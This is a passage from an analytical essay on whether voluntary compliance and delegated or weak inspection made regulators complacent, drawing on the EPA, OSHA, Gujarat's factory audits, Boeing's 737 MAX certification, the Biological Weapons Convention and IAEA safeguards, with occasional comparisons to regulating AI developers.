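There was reason to keep inspecting the companies that joined. In 1989–90, 42% of them had faced enforcement action, compared with 10% of those that stayed out. Some of this gap reflects size, because a company with more plants has more chances to face enforcement. But after adjusting for size and other differences, Innes and Sam found that a recent enforcement action made a company about 12 percentage points more likely to join. Weighted by toxicity, participants also released nearly eight times as much of the targeted chemicals per company as non-participants, so a missed inspection could lead to more damage.

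Whether the EPA was complacent depends on whether the programme reduced pollution. Innes and Sam estimate that it did, by more than 45% of participants' average releases in 1990. Between 70% and 85% of the effect came in 1992, the programme's first year, and inspections fell significantly only from 1993. On these estimates the agency made a good bargain, since companies cleaned up before they received the relief. However, Vidovic and Khanna (2011) doubt that the programme reduced emissions at all. They had earlier argued that the apparent effect disappears after allowing for the general decline in pollution over time. Innes and Sam allowed for this decline and still found an effect, though in a broader group of companies.

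If Innes and Sam are right, inspecting these companies less often was mostly sensible targeting. However, the companies had promised to cut 17 chemicals, and a Clean Air Act inspection covers many other requirements. A company could keep its promise while breaking other rules, and fewer inspections would make those violations less likely to be noticed. If Vidovic and Khanna are right, the agency was complacent, because it gave up inspections and got nothing in return.

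### Companies that reported their own violations

The EPA's Audit Policy of 1995 offered lower penalties to companies that admitted to a violation, which was more than they had to do to join 33/50. The agency again insisted that taking part did not replace inspections, and some of its staff told Toffel and Short that they would be more suspicious of a company that confessed.

In the 2008 draft of their study, Toffel and Short matched 688 plants that reported their own violations with thousands of others in the same industry that had the same numbers of inspections, violations and enforcement actions over the previous two years. After reporting, these plants had 17% fewer inspections than their matches. They also had 20% fewer abnormal releases of toxic chemicals, such as those from leaking or ruptured tanks, or about one fewer every three years.

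Inspections and abnormal releases fell mainly at plants with clean recent records, where each dropped by 23%. This is the best example of sensible targeting among these programmes, because officials relaxed inspections only where the plants' records and later behaviour supported it. In their published 2011 article, Toffel and Short describe officials using self-reports as a rule of thumb for finding companies that police themselves effectively.

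Pfaff and Sanchirico (2004), in *Big field, small potatoes*, compared the violations that companies disclosed under the Audit Policy with those that the EPA found itself. The disclosed violations were typically minor. More than 90% concerned reporting and record-keeping, and few involved emissions. Pfaff and Sanchirico speculated that some companies disclosed minor violations as "red herrings" to discourage inspectors from looking for larger ones. Toffel and Short's results count against this as a general explanation, since plants with clean records did seem to improve. But they measured the improvement with the plants' own reports of abnormal releases, and a company that wanted to mislead inspectors could leave releases out of those reports too.

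The size of the reward for self-auditing also matters. Many American states passed their own laws to encourage companies to audit themselves. Innes, in *Statutory Rewards to Environmental Self-Auditing*, found that limited legal protection reduced both pollution and the need for enforcement, whereas sweeping immunity increased pollution. A reduced fine for confessing still gives a company a reason to avoid the violation, but a company that expects no penalty may decide it is cheaper to pollute and confess.

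### Workplaces exempt from routine inspections

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) went further than the EPA and openly promised volunteers fewer inspections. Under its Voluntary Protection Programs, which began in 1982, workplaces with exemplary safety systems and low injury rates are exempt from routine inspections. OSHA still inspects them after a death, a serious injury or a worker's complaint. The number of participating workplaces more than doubled from 1,039 in 2003 to 2,174 in 2008, and the chemical industry had more of them than any other industry.

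Getting into OSHA's programme was fairly hard. OSHA staff spent about four days at each workplace, checking its injury records, interviewing workers and touring the site. No AI developer had to pass a comparable review before publishing a safety framework. Once admitted, the best-rated sites had another full review only every three to five years, and reported their own injury rates in between. Some of the reviewers worked at other workplaces in the programme.

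The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined whether the exempt workplaces still deserved their status. GAO's *OSHA's Voluntary Protection Programs* (2009) identified 30 sites where workers had died between January 2003 and August 2008. After each death, OSHA's rules required its regional offices to consider whether the site should stay in the programme, but the programme's files contained no record that they had done so.

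Interviews and inspection records showed that five of the 30 sites withdrew, OSHA put five on a year's probation, and three were still under investigation. The other 17 stayed in the programme until their next scheduled review. One of these had three fatal accidents in five years. At another, inspectors investigating a death found ten violations, seven of them serious, but OSHA let it keep the programme's highest rating.

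Thirty-two workers died at these 30 sites in more than five years, and OSHA often left a site's exemption in place even after receiving strong evidence that the site might no longer deserve it. The findings do not show that the exemption made anyone less safe. Thirty-two deaths may not be many for a programme that covered more than 885,000 workers by 2008, and GAO did not compare the sites with similar workplaces outside the programme.

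The injury figures had similar problems. Sites needed a low injury rate to take part, but at 12% of them at least one three-year average rate was higher than the industry average. One site reported a rate of 10.0 in an industry that averaged 2.4. The true figures may have been worse, since sites' own reports disagreed with what OSHA found on visits in 35% of the cases where GAO could compare them. One site had reported no injuries for a period in which OSHA calculated a rate of 1.7. In almost 80% of the cases GAO reviewed, regional offices had not obtained the approval they needed to see workers' medical records, so they could not verify the rates properly. Some workers told GAO that managers used the programme's requirements to press them not to report injuries.

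OSHA was complacent. It reduced its checks because it believed the sites were safe, and that belief rested largely on the sites' own figures. The exemption also gave managers a reason to keep reported injuries low whether or not the workplace was safe. An AI regulator that inspected developers less if they reported few incidents would give them the same incentive.

OSHA also had its own reasons not to scrutinise sites too closely. Its national office set each region an annual target for new sites, so a region that removed a site would fall further behind. In 2008 the agency relaxed the injury-rate requirement. Officials defended the programme by noting that participants' injury rates were about half their industries' averages, but those rates came from the same unreliable reports, and OSHA had chosen the sites for their low rates. It had commissioned a study of the programme's effects, but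 only 34% of the sites completed the questionnaire and nobody checked their answers.

An outside audit led to fixes for some of these problems. In June 2009 the U.S. Department of Labor, OSHA's parent department, announced that it would address them. According to GAO, OSHA then told its regional offices to document what they did after each death and to compare sites' reported injury rates with what reviewers found. It also started annual audits of the regions' files. A broader internal review in 2012 made 34 more recommendations, and the agency had fully carried out nine of them by the following March.

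## Auditors chosen by the companies they check: Gujarat's factories and Boeing

OSHA relied on workplaces' own injury figures. An outside auditor could check such figures, but the company under audit usually chooses and pays the auditor. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a randomised trial in the Indian state of Gujarat that tested how much this arrangement affects what auditors report. The trial's evidence is stronger than any from the American voluntary programmes because the researchers chose at random which factories got a different kind of audit.

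The law required checks on both Gujarat's factories and Boeing's aircraft, so neither case shows the effect of a voluntary pledge. Both are still relevant because companies that volunteer for outside review usually pick the reviewer, as Anthropic and OpenAI did with their embedded evaluators.

### How factories bought their audits

In 1996 Gujarat's High Court ordered highly polluting factories to submit a yearly audit because the state's own inspections seemed to be failing. Each factory in the study had to hire a private audit firm. The firm's staff were supposed to visit for about a day in each of three seasons, measure air and water pollution, and report to both the factory and the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

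The court had tried to limit conflicts of interest. Audit teams needed relevant degrees and a new certificate every two years, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. The regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports.

The prices suggested that these safeguards weren't working. Duflo and colleagues estimated that a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in their study, cost about 40,000 rupees (roughly $800). Factories reported paying 24,000 on average, and some auditors and factories said a report could cost as little as 10,000. Many auditors were probably skipping some measurements. A factory could shop around for a lenient auditor, and a reputation for leniency brought an auditor more work.

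These audits do not seem to have made the regulator complacent, because it did not believe them. Its staff treated reviewing them as a formality and kept inspecting factories themselves. In the year before the trial, they visited nearly four-fifths of the plants in the study, and about one plant in ten had its water or electricity cut off. Industry asked the High Court to abolish the audits, arguing that the regulator never followed them up, but the court refused.

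### What the trial changed

Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to study all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions, around Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly assigned about half to a reformed audit system in 2009 and 2010 and left the rest under the old one.

Under the reform, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the assignment. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover real measurements and a modest profit. Staff from engineering colleges then made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched the colleges'. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

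Rechecking a fifth of the readings is a stronger deterrent than it may sound. Suppose an auditor invents the results of ten visits, and each has an independent 20% chance of a recheck. The chance that all ten escape is

0.8^10 ≈ 0.11

so the colleges would recheck at least one of them about 89% of the time.

### More honest reports and less pollution

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulate matter, the fine dust and droplets in smoke. When the colleges repeated the measurements, they found that 59% did. Auditors had placed 73% of their readings between 75% and 100% of the limit, where only 19% of the colleges' readings fell.

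The estimates for all pollutants together imply the following shares of readings above the legal limit.

| | Auditors' reports | Colleges' rechecks | Violations missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old system | 15.5% | 44.3% | 28.8 points |
| Reformed system | 33.1% | 38.5% | 5.4 points |

The reform therefore cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some auditors still misreported, and their particulate readings continued to cluster suspiciously just below the limit.

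Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more violations at plants under the reformed system. This is good evidence that the incentives changed the firms' behaviour, and that the improvement was not merely due to more honest firms taking over the work.

The factories also became cleaner. A separate survey about six months after the last audits found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the reformed plants than at the others. The difference was mostly in water pollution, and air pollution did not change by a statistically significant amount. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the result, and capping the highest 1% of readings reduces the estimate to 0.11 standard deviations.

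The share of readings within the legal limits rose by less than three percentage points, which was not significant either. Most of the improvement came from the dirtiest plants, which polluted less but did not necessarily meet the limits. These plants also faced the greatest risk of serious penalties. When the regulator's own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, it threatened to close the plant or cut off its utilities over 70% of the time. For readings less than one and a half times the limit, it did so less than 10% of the time. Accurate audits seem to have changed behaviour mainly where factories expected serious penalties.

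The reform also had little effect on whether factories filed an audit. About three in ten failed to file one in a typical year under either system, and Duflo and colleagues suspect that under the old system some of these factories were especially dirty.

### Which part of the reform mattered

The trial cannot show how much each change contributed, because the researchers introduced them as a package. They had too few plants to test each change separately, and they argue that some would not have worked alone. Without rechecks, an auditor could take a higher fee and still invent the readings. If factories kept choosing their auditors, rechecks would have to outweigh the business an auditor could gain from a reputation for leniency. Random assignment would not help much if the fee were too low to pay for measurements.

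Two findings suggest that accuracy pay and rechecking each mattered, though neither comes from a randomised comparison. Reported pollution at the reformed plants had been falling during the first year, but jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when pay for accuracy began. Reports from the other plants showed no such jump. Late in the trial, the colleges also rechecked some plants under the old system, where auditors had not expected it. Audit firms whose clients had recently been rechecked then reported more accurately on plants under that system.

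It is therefore unclear how much a company's audits would improve if someone else chose the auditor but nobody repeated any of the work. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the whole package cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits worth $7,300. They also warn that the effects might fade after two years if the colleges began to collude with the auditors.

### Boeing employees acting for the regulator

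The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify a new aircraft design before airlines can fly it. It has let people in the industry do some of this work for more than 50 years, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). A programme created in 2005 widened the range of tasks the FAA could hand to a unit inside a company. The members of Boeing's unit, known as authorised representatives, were Boeing employees who judged on the FAA's behalf whether a design met its rules. The FAA was supposed to delegate well-understood, low-risk decisions and stay directly involved in novel or safety-critical ones.

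Two nearly new 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. In both crashes, false readings from a single sensor activated MCAS, new software that automatically pushed the plane's nose down, and the pilots could not recover.

The committee investigated for 18 months and obtained an estimated 600,000 pages of records. Its Democratic staff wrote the report, which the committee's Republicans called "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. But much of the most damaging evidence comes from Boeing's own emails, meeting minutes and surveys.

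### What the FAA didn't know

The FAA could give risky systems more attention only if it knew which ones they were. In June 2013 Boeing employees planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because presenting it as new might lead to "a greater certification and training impact". An authorised representative agreed to the plan, and the committee found no evidence that this person told the FAA about it.

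In March 2016 Boeing's managers approved a redesign that gave MCAS more power over the aircraft at low speeds. Hours later, the company asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who agreed learned of the redesign only after the first crash.

Some of Boeing's authorised representatives knew about the danger. In 2015 one asked whether a single sensor failure could affect MCAS. In 2016 a representative raised concerns inside Boeing about faulty sensor data and repeated MCAS activation, but did not tell the FAA. Four representatives knew that a test pilot in a simulator had taken more than ten seconds to respond to an unexpected MCAS activation, and that the pilot had considered the situation "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. The committee found no evidence that any of the four representatives passed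 this on, and in some of these cases no rule required them to.

They also had reasons to keep quiet. In a survey Boeing conducted in November 2016, 39% of the representatives who responded said they had experienced "undue pressure", and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it.

The committee concluded that excessive delegation had eroded the FAA's ability to oversee Boeing. This looks like crowding out, since people inside Boeing did checks that the FAA might otherwise have done itself. But the committee did not examine delegation at other manufacturers, so it had no comparison to show whether the FAA would have caught the flaw by doing more of the checks itself.

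The FAA also made mistakes that delegation doesn't explain. The committee found that FAA managers had sided with Boeing over rudder cables on the MAX and lightning protection on the 787, overruling agency experts who had spotted problems.

Earlier misconduct had cost Boeing little. In December 2015 it paid $12 million to settle a set of FAA cases, some of which involved employees who had represented Boeing when they were supposed to represent the FAA. It risked another $24 million if it broke the agreement. Boeing's gross profit between 2010 and 2015 was more than $80 billion.

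### The case for delegation

The people best able to check an aircraft often work for the company that designed it. The House committee acknowledges in its report that aviation authorities around the world delegate work for this reason, and that the FAA has delegated more as aircraft have become more complex. An outside inspector would have to learn much of the design from the engineers being inspected. The FAA also has a limited staff, and approving routine parts leaves them less time for flight controls. Flying became much safer in the two decades before the crashes, while the FAA was delegating heavily, so delegation is compatible with a good safety record.

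The history of the MAX partly supports this defence. More than two years before the first crash, Boeing's own representatives questioned MCAS's reliance on a single sensor and warned about repeated activation. FAA engineers working from Boeing's description of the system might never have thought to raise either issue. But the Boeing representatives were not required to share what they knew, and may have feared the consequences of doing so.

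The FAA still needs experts who can decide what it can safely delegate. They must be able to recognise a safety-critical system even when a company describes it as a minor addition, and that becomes harder if they rarely do detailed work on new designs. The committee's evidence that the FAA lacked information is clearer than its evidence that FAA staff had lost skills. But in the FAA's draft staff survey, 54% of respondents in its aircraft certification service thought that the agency did not delegate appropriately.

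### Why Gujarat's reform would not have been enough

In Gujarat, auditors got more business by pleasing the factory owners. Everyone knew which pollutants to measure, and a college could repeat the auditors' measurements with the same kind of equipment. The reform worked by making it less profitable to misreport the readings.

Boeing's representatives also had a conflict of interest, and the FAA lacked the knowledge it needed to check their work. If the FAA had assigned the representatives at random and paid them from a central fund, they might have felt freer to raise concerns. But an honest auditor who saw only Boeing's early description of MCAS could still have approved the system without learning about the redesign. And no one could have rechecked the assumption about pilots' reaction times without realising that it mattered.

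Gujarat's regulator distrusted the audits and continued its own inspections, whereas the FAA relied on Boeing's representatives for part of its work. Distrusted audits waste money, but a flawed check can replace a better one when the regulator trusts it.

### The 2020 law and what followed

In October 2018, the month of the first crash, Congress enacted a law requiring the FAA to "delegate fully" the functions listed in a company's approved manual, with some exceptions. Congress removed that requirement in December 2020 through the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, according to the notes to the U.S. Code.

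The new law requires the FAA to approve the members of each company's unit directly and to appoint safety advisers who communicate with them throughout certification, according to AVweb's *Congress Passes "Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act"*. The Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification* adds that the FAA must update its guidance on how pilots interact with an aircraft's systems. Manufacturers must adopt formal systems for managing safety risks. The law also tightens the rules on delegating key safety features, which Travel Weekly's *Pilots praise beefed-up FAA aircraft certification* described as a ban.

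These measures should make it easier for representatives to tell the FAA what they know. But as Flying (2021) noted, the overall structure remained in place, and companies still do much of the certification work themselves.

The FAA appears to have taken a closer role in approving designs. In August 2026, it certified another version of the aircraft, the MAX-7, after almost a decade of review. The FAA (2026) said it had performed or directly reviewed significant work on safety-critical areas, including flight controls and warnings to pilots. It also required changes to the flight-control software, the alerting system and the engine's anti-ice system. This is the agency's own account, but the redesigns suggest that the review was more than a formality.

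After the crashes, the FAA restricted Boeing's authority to perform the final check on each finished aircraft, but it has since loosened those restrictions. It stopped letting Boeing issue airworthiness certificates for the MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. This did not prevent every manufacturing failure. In January 2024, more than four years after the FAA took control of MAX certificates, a panel flew off an Alaska Airlines MAX in mid-air. The agency then limited production to 38 MAX jets a month, and it had raised the cap to 47 by the summer of 2026 (Funk, 2026, *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy*).

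In September 2025 the FAA (2025) began letting Boeing issue certificates for some aircraft again, and the company and the agency took alternate weeks. In July 2026, after eight months of comparable findings about production quality, the FAA (2026) let Boeing resume issuing certificates for all MAX and 787 aircraft.

Alternating weeks between Boeing's inspectors and the FAA's was a sensible test, because Boeing's should have found fewer faults if they were lenient. It was weaker than the rechecks in Gujarat, though, where the colleges arrived unannounced and repeated the same measurements. Boeing knew which weeks were its own, and presumably knew that good results would help it regain its powers. The test also covered only the production of finished aircraft, whereas the MAX's fatal flaw was in its design.

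The FAA says it will continue to inspect and audit Boeing's production, and that its inspectors can now spend more time looking for problems earlier in the process. The same argument can justify inspecting reliable volunteers less often, and it depends on the FAA noticing when Boeing's standards slip. In November 2026 the Transportation Department's inspector general opened an audit of how well the FAA oversees aircraft manufacturers and their suppliers, according to Focal News' *FAA's Oversight of Boeing Under New Scrutiny as Inspector General Opens Audit* (2026).

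## The Biological Weapons Convention, a ban without inspections

The FAA had the legal power to examine Boeing's designs, even when it left the work to Boeing's employees. The Biological Weapons Convention bans its 189 member countries from developing, making or stockpiling germ weapons. The ban is legally binding, unlike an AI company's pledge, but the convention has no inspectors and gives nobody a power like the FAA's to check compliance. The Soviet Union violated it on a huge scale for about 17 years.

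### Why the treaty had no inspectors

In November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, whatever other countries did. The United States destroyed its stocks over the next few years. Britain had already abandoned its programme and proposed a treaty. According to *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014), the British draft included on-site verification and a ban on research. The Soviet Union opposed a treaty until 1971, when it and the United States negotiated a final text that left out both provisions. Countries signed the convention in April 1972, and it took effect in March 1975.

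According to Leitenberg's *Biological Weapons Arms Control* (1996), the Soviet Union would not consider any on-site inspection until the second half of the 1980s. American officials expected it to refuse, and Cross (2021) reports that the US negotiator called the convention a "gentleman's agreement". A member that suspected another of cheating could ask for consultations or complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

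The alternative to the convention in 1972 was probably no treaty at all, so the convention did not displace an available inspection system.

### The secret programme

At the end of 1971, as its diplomats were agreeing to the ban, the Soviet leadership approved a massive expansion of its biological weapons programme. The new work used genetic engineering to make germs hardier, deadlier and more resistant to antibiotics. The programme grew to between 40 and 50 facilities, many of them under a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. At least seven or eight plants were kept ready for a major war, and together they could have begun producing thousands of tons of biological agents within a year of being ordered to.

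*The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) gives much of the credit for the program to Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who advised the Politburo. Soviet biology had fallen far behind the West's, and Ovchinnikov probably concluded that only the promise of new weapons would persuade the leadership to pay for catching up. The army's General Staff, which had the final say on such weapons, believed that the United States was ahead militarily, and neither this belief nor Ovchinnikov's wish to catch up in biology depended on the treaty.

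The programme's last years are fairly well documented because Leitenberg could draw on Central Committee documents from 1986 to 1992, but the papers on the original decision remain secret. Zilinskas relied largely on the memories of Biopreparat scientists and managers, who were not senior enough to know what the Politburo had discussed.

Accounts also differ on how much an American deception mattered. In the 1960s the FBI and the US Army began feeding Soviet intelligence false information about American weapons research. After Nixon's announcement, a double agent told the Soviets that the United States was secretly continuing its programme. Leitenberg and Zilinskas wrote in their joint history that a false belief about American work may have led to a huge expansion of Soviet anthrax production, according to Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012). Two years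 later Leitenberg concluded that the deception had not affected the decision to violate the convention. Both could be right, since the Soviet Union might have violated the convention anyway but made more anthrax because of the false belief.

The episode also shows that the lack of inspections can hurt a country that keeps its word. The United States had stopped, but it had no inspectors' report to show a suspicious rival, and its own agents were spreading the story that it hadn't.

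### Sverdlovsk and the defectors

In April 1979 an anthrax outbreak killed dozens of people in Sverdlovsk, a Soviet city with a military biological laboratory. The Soviet government blamed tainted meat. American officials suspected a laboratory accident and raised the matter with Moscow six or seven times under Presidents Carter and Reagan. Soviet diplomats replied that the complaints were damaging the convention. The convention gave the Americans no right to visit the site, so they could not establish the cause.

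From 1984 the United States declared every year that the Soviet Union was breaking the treaty. In a report with a chapter on Sverdlovsk, the US Defense Intelligence Agency judged the Soviet biological effort too large for any peaceful or protective purpose.

Much stronger evidence came from inside the programme in October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its main institutes, defected to Britain. Between May 1990 and July 1991, American and British leaders and officials pressed Mikhail Gorbachev and his foreign minister on as many as fifteen occasions to close the programme. Politburo documents show that Gorbachev knew about it, but he repeatedly denied that it existed. The treaty had not reassured the two governments, but they kept the dispute private because they did not want to weaken Gorbachev further while he was losing control of the country.

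Boris Yeltsin, Gorbachev's successor in Moscow, admitted under American pressure in January 1992 that there had been "a lag in implementing" the convention. The US government concluded that the violations had continued until at least March of that year.

The prospect of inspections affected Soviet plans before any inspector arrived. By November 1986 the Politburo expected a future chemical weapons treaty to bring foreign visitors to Soviet sites, and it began discussing what to do about the biological programme. It considered destroying the stockpiles but keeping everything else, which would have made the programme smaller and easier to hide. Destruction apparently did not start until late 1989.

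### Why the visits broke down

In September 1992 Russia, Britain and the United States agreed to inspect each other's laboratories. They planned visits to non-military sites at any time with unrestricted access, and Russia also promised access to its military sites. Western teams who visited Russian facilities in 1993 and 1994 found what an American newspaper report called a "substantial infrastructure with no commercial purpose", much of it still intact.

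American and British teams never got into Russia's military laboratories. Russian negotiators insisted on settling detailed rules and definitions first, and demanded access to American military medical laboratories overseas in return. Russia agreed in principle in May 1995 that visits to the military sites could begin that August, but Leitenberg notes that none had taken place by the following May. The talks ended in 1996. Yeltsin had promised to dismiss the officers who ran the biological weapons programme, but he left them in their posts even though they had advised him to continue it.

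Because the visits were mutual, Russia could answer each Western request with a demand of its own. It also faced few consequences for stalling. The United States and the European Union gained access to the former civilian laboratories by paying to convert them to legitimate work, but according to Leitenberg, the three main military laboratories were still closed to outsiders as of 2014.

### Whether the treaty made the West look away

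The convention seems to have made some people complacent. Leitenberg recalls that most arms control specialists assumed biological warfare had been "removed from the scene".

Intelligence agencies are a better test, because they were the only outsiders with much chance of finding the programme. They knew little about it before the treaty. The Soviet Union had been working on biological weapons since 1928, yet a secret American estimate in 1954 identified no specific Soviet project. Another, in 1963, described an active research effort but reported no factory for mass production and no evidence of a stockpile. By the mid-1980s, with the treaty in force, the United States was openly accusing the Soviet Union of cheating.

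This comparison is rough because satellites improved and the programme grew over the same period. American knowledge might have increased faster without the treaty. A better test would compare the number of analysts working on Soviet biology before and after 1972.

Still, the agencies' failures elsewhere suggest that they mainly lacked the means to detect such programmes. War on the Rocks explains that outsiders can usually detect biological weapons work once it reaches large-scale production, testing and military training, but the earlier stages are much harder to find. It calls most agencies' record "dismal" and lists programmes they missed or misjudged in Iraq, Rhodesia, South Africa and Chile as well as the Soviet Union. Rhodesia never belonged to the convention, and Iraq did not ratify it until 1991, after the Gulf War, so trust in the treaty can hardly explain the agencies' failures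 in those two cases.

### Declarations that nobody checks

Members agreed in 1986 to exchange information every year about certain laboratories and other biological activities. These declarations are voluntary, and for most of the convention's history fewer than half of the members filed one in a given year. No international body is responsible for checking whether the declarations are true.

The Soviet Union filed its first declaration in October 1987. It listed five laboratories under the Ministry of Defence, including the one at Sverdlovsk, while the government maintained that all its work was peaceful. In 1992 Russia had to describe its past weapons programmes on a new form. American officials complained that Russia disclosed less in some respects than the Soviet Union had in 1988, and Russia's 1994 declaration added nothing about the old programme.

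The declarations were of some use. Leitenberg credits the Soviet submission of 1989 and Pasechnik's evidence with exposing the network of nominally civilian laboratories. A false or incomplete declaration can help a government that has other information to compare it with, such as reports from spies or defectors, but is much less useful to a country without such sources.

### The argument over weak inspections

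In 1995 members began negotiating a protocol that would have added compulsory declarations, visits to declared sites and investigations of suspected violations. The United States withdrew its support in July 2001.

The US negotiator, Donald Mahley, gave the reasons for rejecting the protocol in a speech reproduced in International Information Programs' *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001). He said that the United States alone had thousands of relevant facilities, perhaps tens of thousands, because almost any sizeable biological laboratory could work on weapons. He argued that the protocol would have covered an almost random selection of them, that inspectors would have visited only some of those, and that most visits would have gone to the countries least likely to cheat. The visits would also have put commercial secrets and research on defences against germ weapons at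 risk, he said.

Suppose, hypothetically, that a country has 10,000 relevant laboratories, declares 500 and receives 50 visits a year. The chance that inspectors visit any particular laboratory is

500/10,000 × 50/500 = 0.5%

A government can rule out routine visits to its weapons work by hiding it at an undeclared laboratory, which only a special investigation could reach.

That November John Bolton, the State Department official responsible for arms control, went further, arguing that the protocol would give cheats a stamp of approval while "lulling us into a false sense of security" (International Information Programs, *Bolton Says Iraq, North Korea Violate Biological Weapons Pact*, 2001). Governor Newsom used almost the same phrase when he vetoed California's first AI safety bill.

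Bolton's argument combines two claims. One is that the inspections would miss cheats, and Mahley gave good reasons to believe this about routine visits. The other is that governments would relax when inspectors found nothing. They would have little reason to. Suppose officials think there is a 20% chance that a country is cheating, and that a year of inspections would catch a cheat 10% of the time. After a year in which inspectors find nothing, the chance is

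(0.2 × 0.9) ÷ (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8) ≈ 18%

Officials who understood how weak the inspections were would remain almost as suspicious as before. Bolton offered no evidence that the inspections would reassure them, and his own government clearly understood the weaknesses. Members could already announce their compliance without receiving any visits, so his objection also applies to the convention without a protocol, which the United States continued to support.

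Supporters of the protocol had a more modest aim than Bolton's criticism implied. They hoped that declarations, visits and investigations together would make a government less sure that it could hide a weapons programme. The protocol was never meant to meet American officials' standard for a verifiable treaty, which, as the Arms Control Association pointed out, required high confidence of detecting a violation before it became a military threat.

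The protocol might have failed even with American support. Ward (2004), in *The BWC Protocol*, blames the collapse largely on countries that wanted to weaken the convention. He had been deputy head of the American delegation, so he had a reason to defend its record, but the proposals he describes support his account. Russia wanted to rule out investigations of suspicious disease outbreaks and to bar evidence from defectors, the two sources that had done most to expose the Soviet programme. Pakistan wanted countries to be able to refuse an investigation on grounds of national security.

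Some delegations considered continuing without the United States, but the chairman decided that this made little sense because the US biotechnology industry was so large, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works to reduce the threat from weapons of mass destruction.

### The talks in 2026

Twenty-five years later, members are still discussing whether to verify the ban. They set up a working group in 2022 to recommend ways of strengthening the convention. By the end of the group's August 2026 session, delegations had formally or informally agreed on 93.5% of the text of its draft report, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). But any delegation can block the whole report, and Russia and Iran raised objections at recent sessions.

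The report won't create an inspectorate even if members adopt it. It would leave verification to another working group, and delegations have argued over whether that group may consider legally binding measures. The current group's last scheduled session opened on 7 December. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, told delegates that the convention still had no way to verify compliance (The Brussels Times, *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons*, 2026).

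Richard Guthrie, who writes the CBW Events reports, believes the convention has nevertheless played a major part in keeping biological weapons rare. This is plausible, because a ban can make a weapon disreputable even if nobody enforces it. But it is hard to test, because germ weapons are difficult to use, and that alone may have put many governments off. By the end of the 1980s, at least half a dozen countries had decided to develop them despite the ban.

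### What inspectors added for chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, is a similar ban with inspections. Members must declare their weapons and certain chemical plants, and an international organisation in The Hague sends inspectors to check them. Mahley argued that this worked because economics confined production of the key ingredients to a limited number of recognisable plants. If someone found an undeclared plant of this kind, the omission would itself be suspicious.

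Any member can also demand a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to any site in another member's territory, declared or not. No country is known to have done so. One reason may be that members fear an inspection would find nothing. In his 2004 article on the failed biological protocol, Ward argued that unless an investigation found conclusive evidence, the suspected country would claim it had been proved innocent.

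Syria shows both the value and the limits of these inspections. It joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus, and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemical weapons material. Inspectors confirmed that this material had left the country or been destroyed. In January 2017 Susan Rice, President Obama's national security adviser, said Syria had verifiably given up its stockpile. In April of that year, a sarin attack killed more than 80 people in Khan Shaykhun, and international investigators held the Syrian government responsible.

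Rice's statement is better evidence of false confidence than anything Bolton cited in 2001. But the inspectors did not share that confidence. They had been reporting gaps in Syria's declaration for years, and the American government could read their reports. The inspections also led to the destruction of a large arsenal, which the biological convention had no means of achieving in the Soviet Union. The main weakness of the inspections was that routine checks began with the sites and stocks Syria had chosen to declare.

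## Nuclear inspections before and after Iraq

Inspectors in Syria started from what the government had declared. Before 1991 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not turn civilian nuclear material into weapons, also rarely looked beyond what governments declared. It inspected Iraq twice a year and found nothing wrong while Iraq ran a large secret weapons programme, much of it on the site the inspectors were visiting. After the programme was discovered, governments gave the IAEA wider powers. By contrast, the missile treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union gave each side a fixed number of inspections a year.

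### How inspectors account for uranium

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which Iraq joined in 1969, most countries have promised not to acquire nuclear weapons and to declare all their nuclear material to the IAEA. Nuclear Engineering International describes material accountancy as the agency's basic check, with seals and cameras in support. A country reports each facility's stock of uranium or plutonium and every delivery and shipment. Inspectors compare these reports with the facility's books, count the items and take their own measurements. Between visits, seals show whether anyone has opened a container, and cameras record movements around it.

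The inspectors then work out

missing material = opening stock + deliveries − shipments − closing stock

If a storage site starts the year with 100 kg of uranium, receives 20 kg and ships 30 kg, it should have 90 kg left. If inspectors measure only 82 kg, they need an explanation for the 8 kg difference, which could come from a measurement error or theft for a weapon.

If inspectors find the full 90 kg, nobody has diverted the declared uranium. But the calculation excludes any uranium that the country bought or mined without reporting it, so it would show no missing material however much unreported uranium there was. Accountancy at declared sites tests what inspectors call the correctness of a declaration, meaning that what it lists is accurate, but not its completeness, meaning that it leaves nothing out.

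### The part of Tuwaitha that nobody visited

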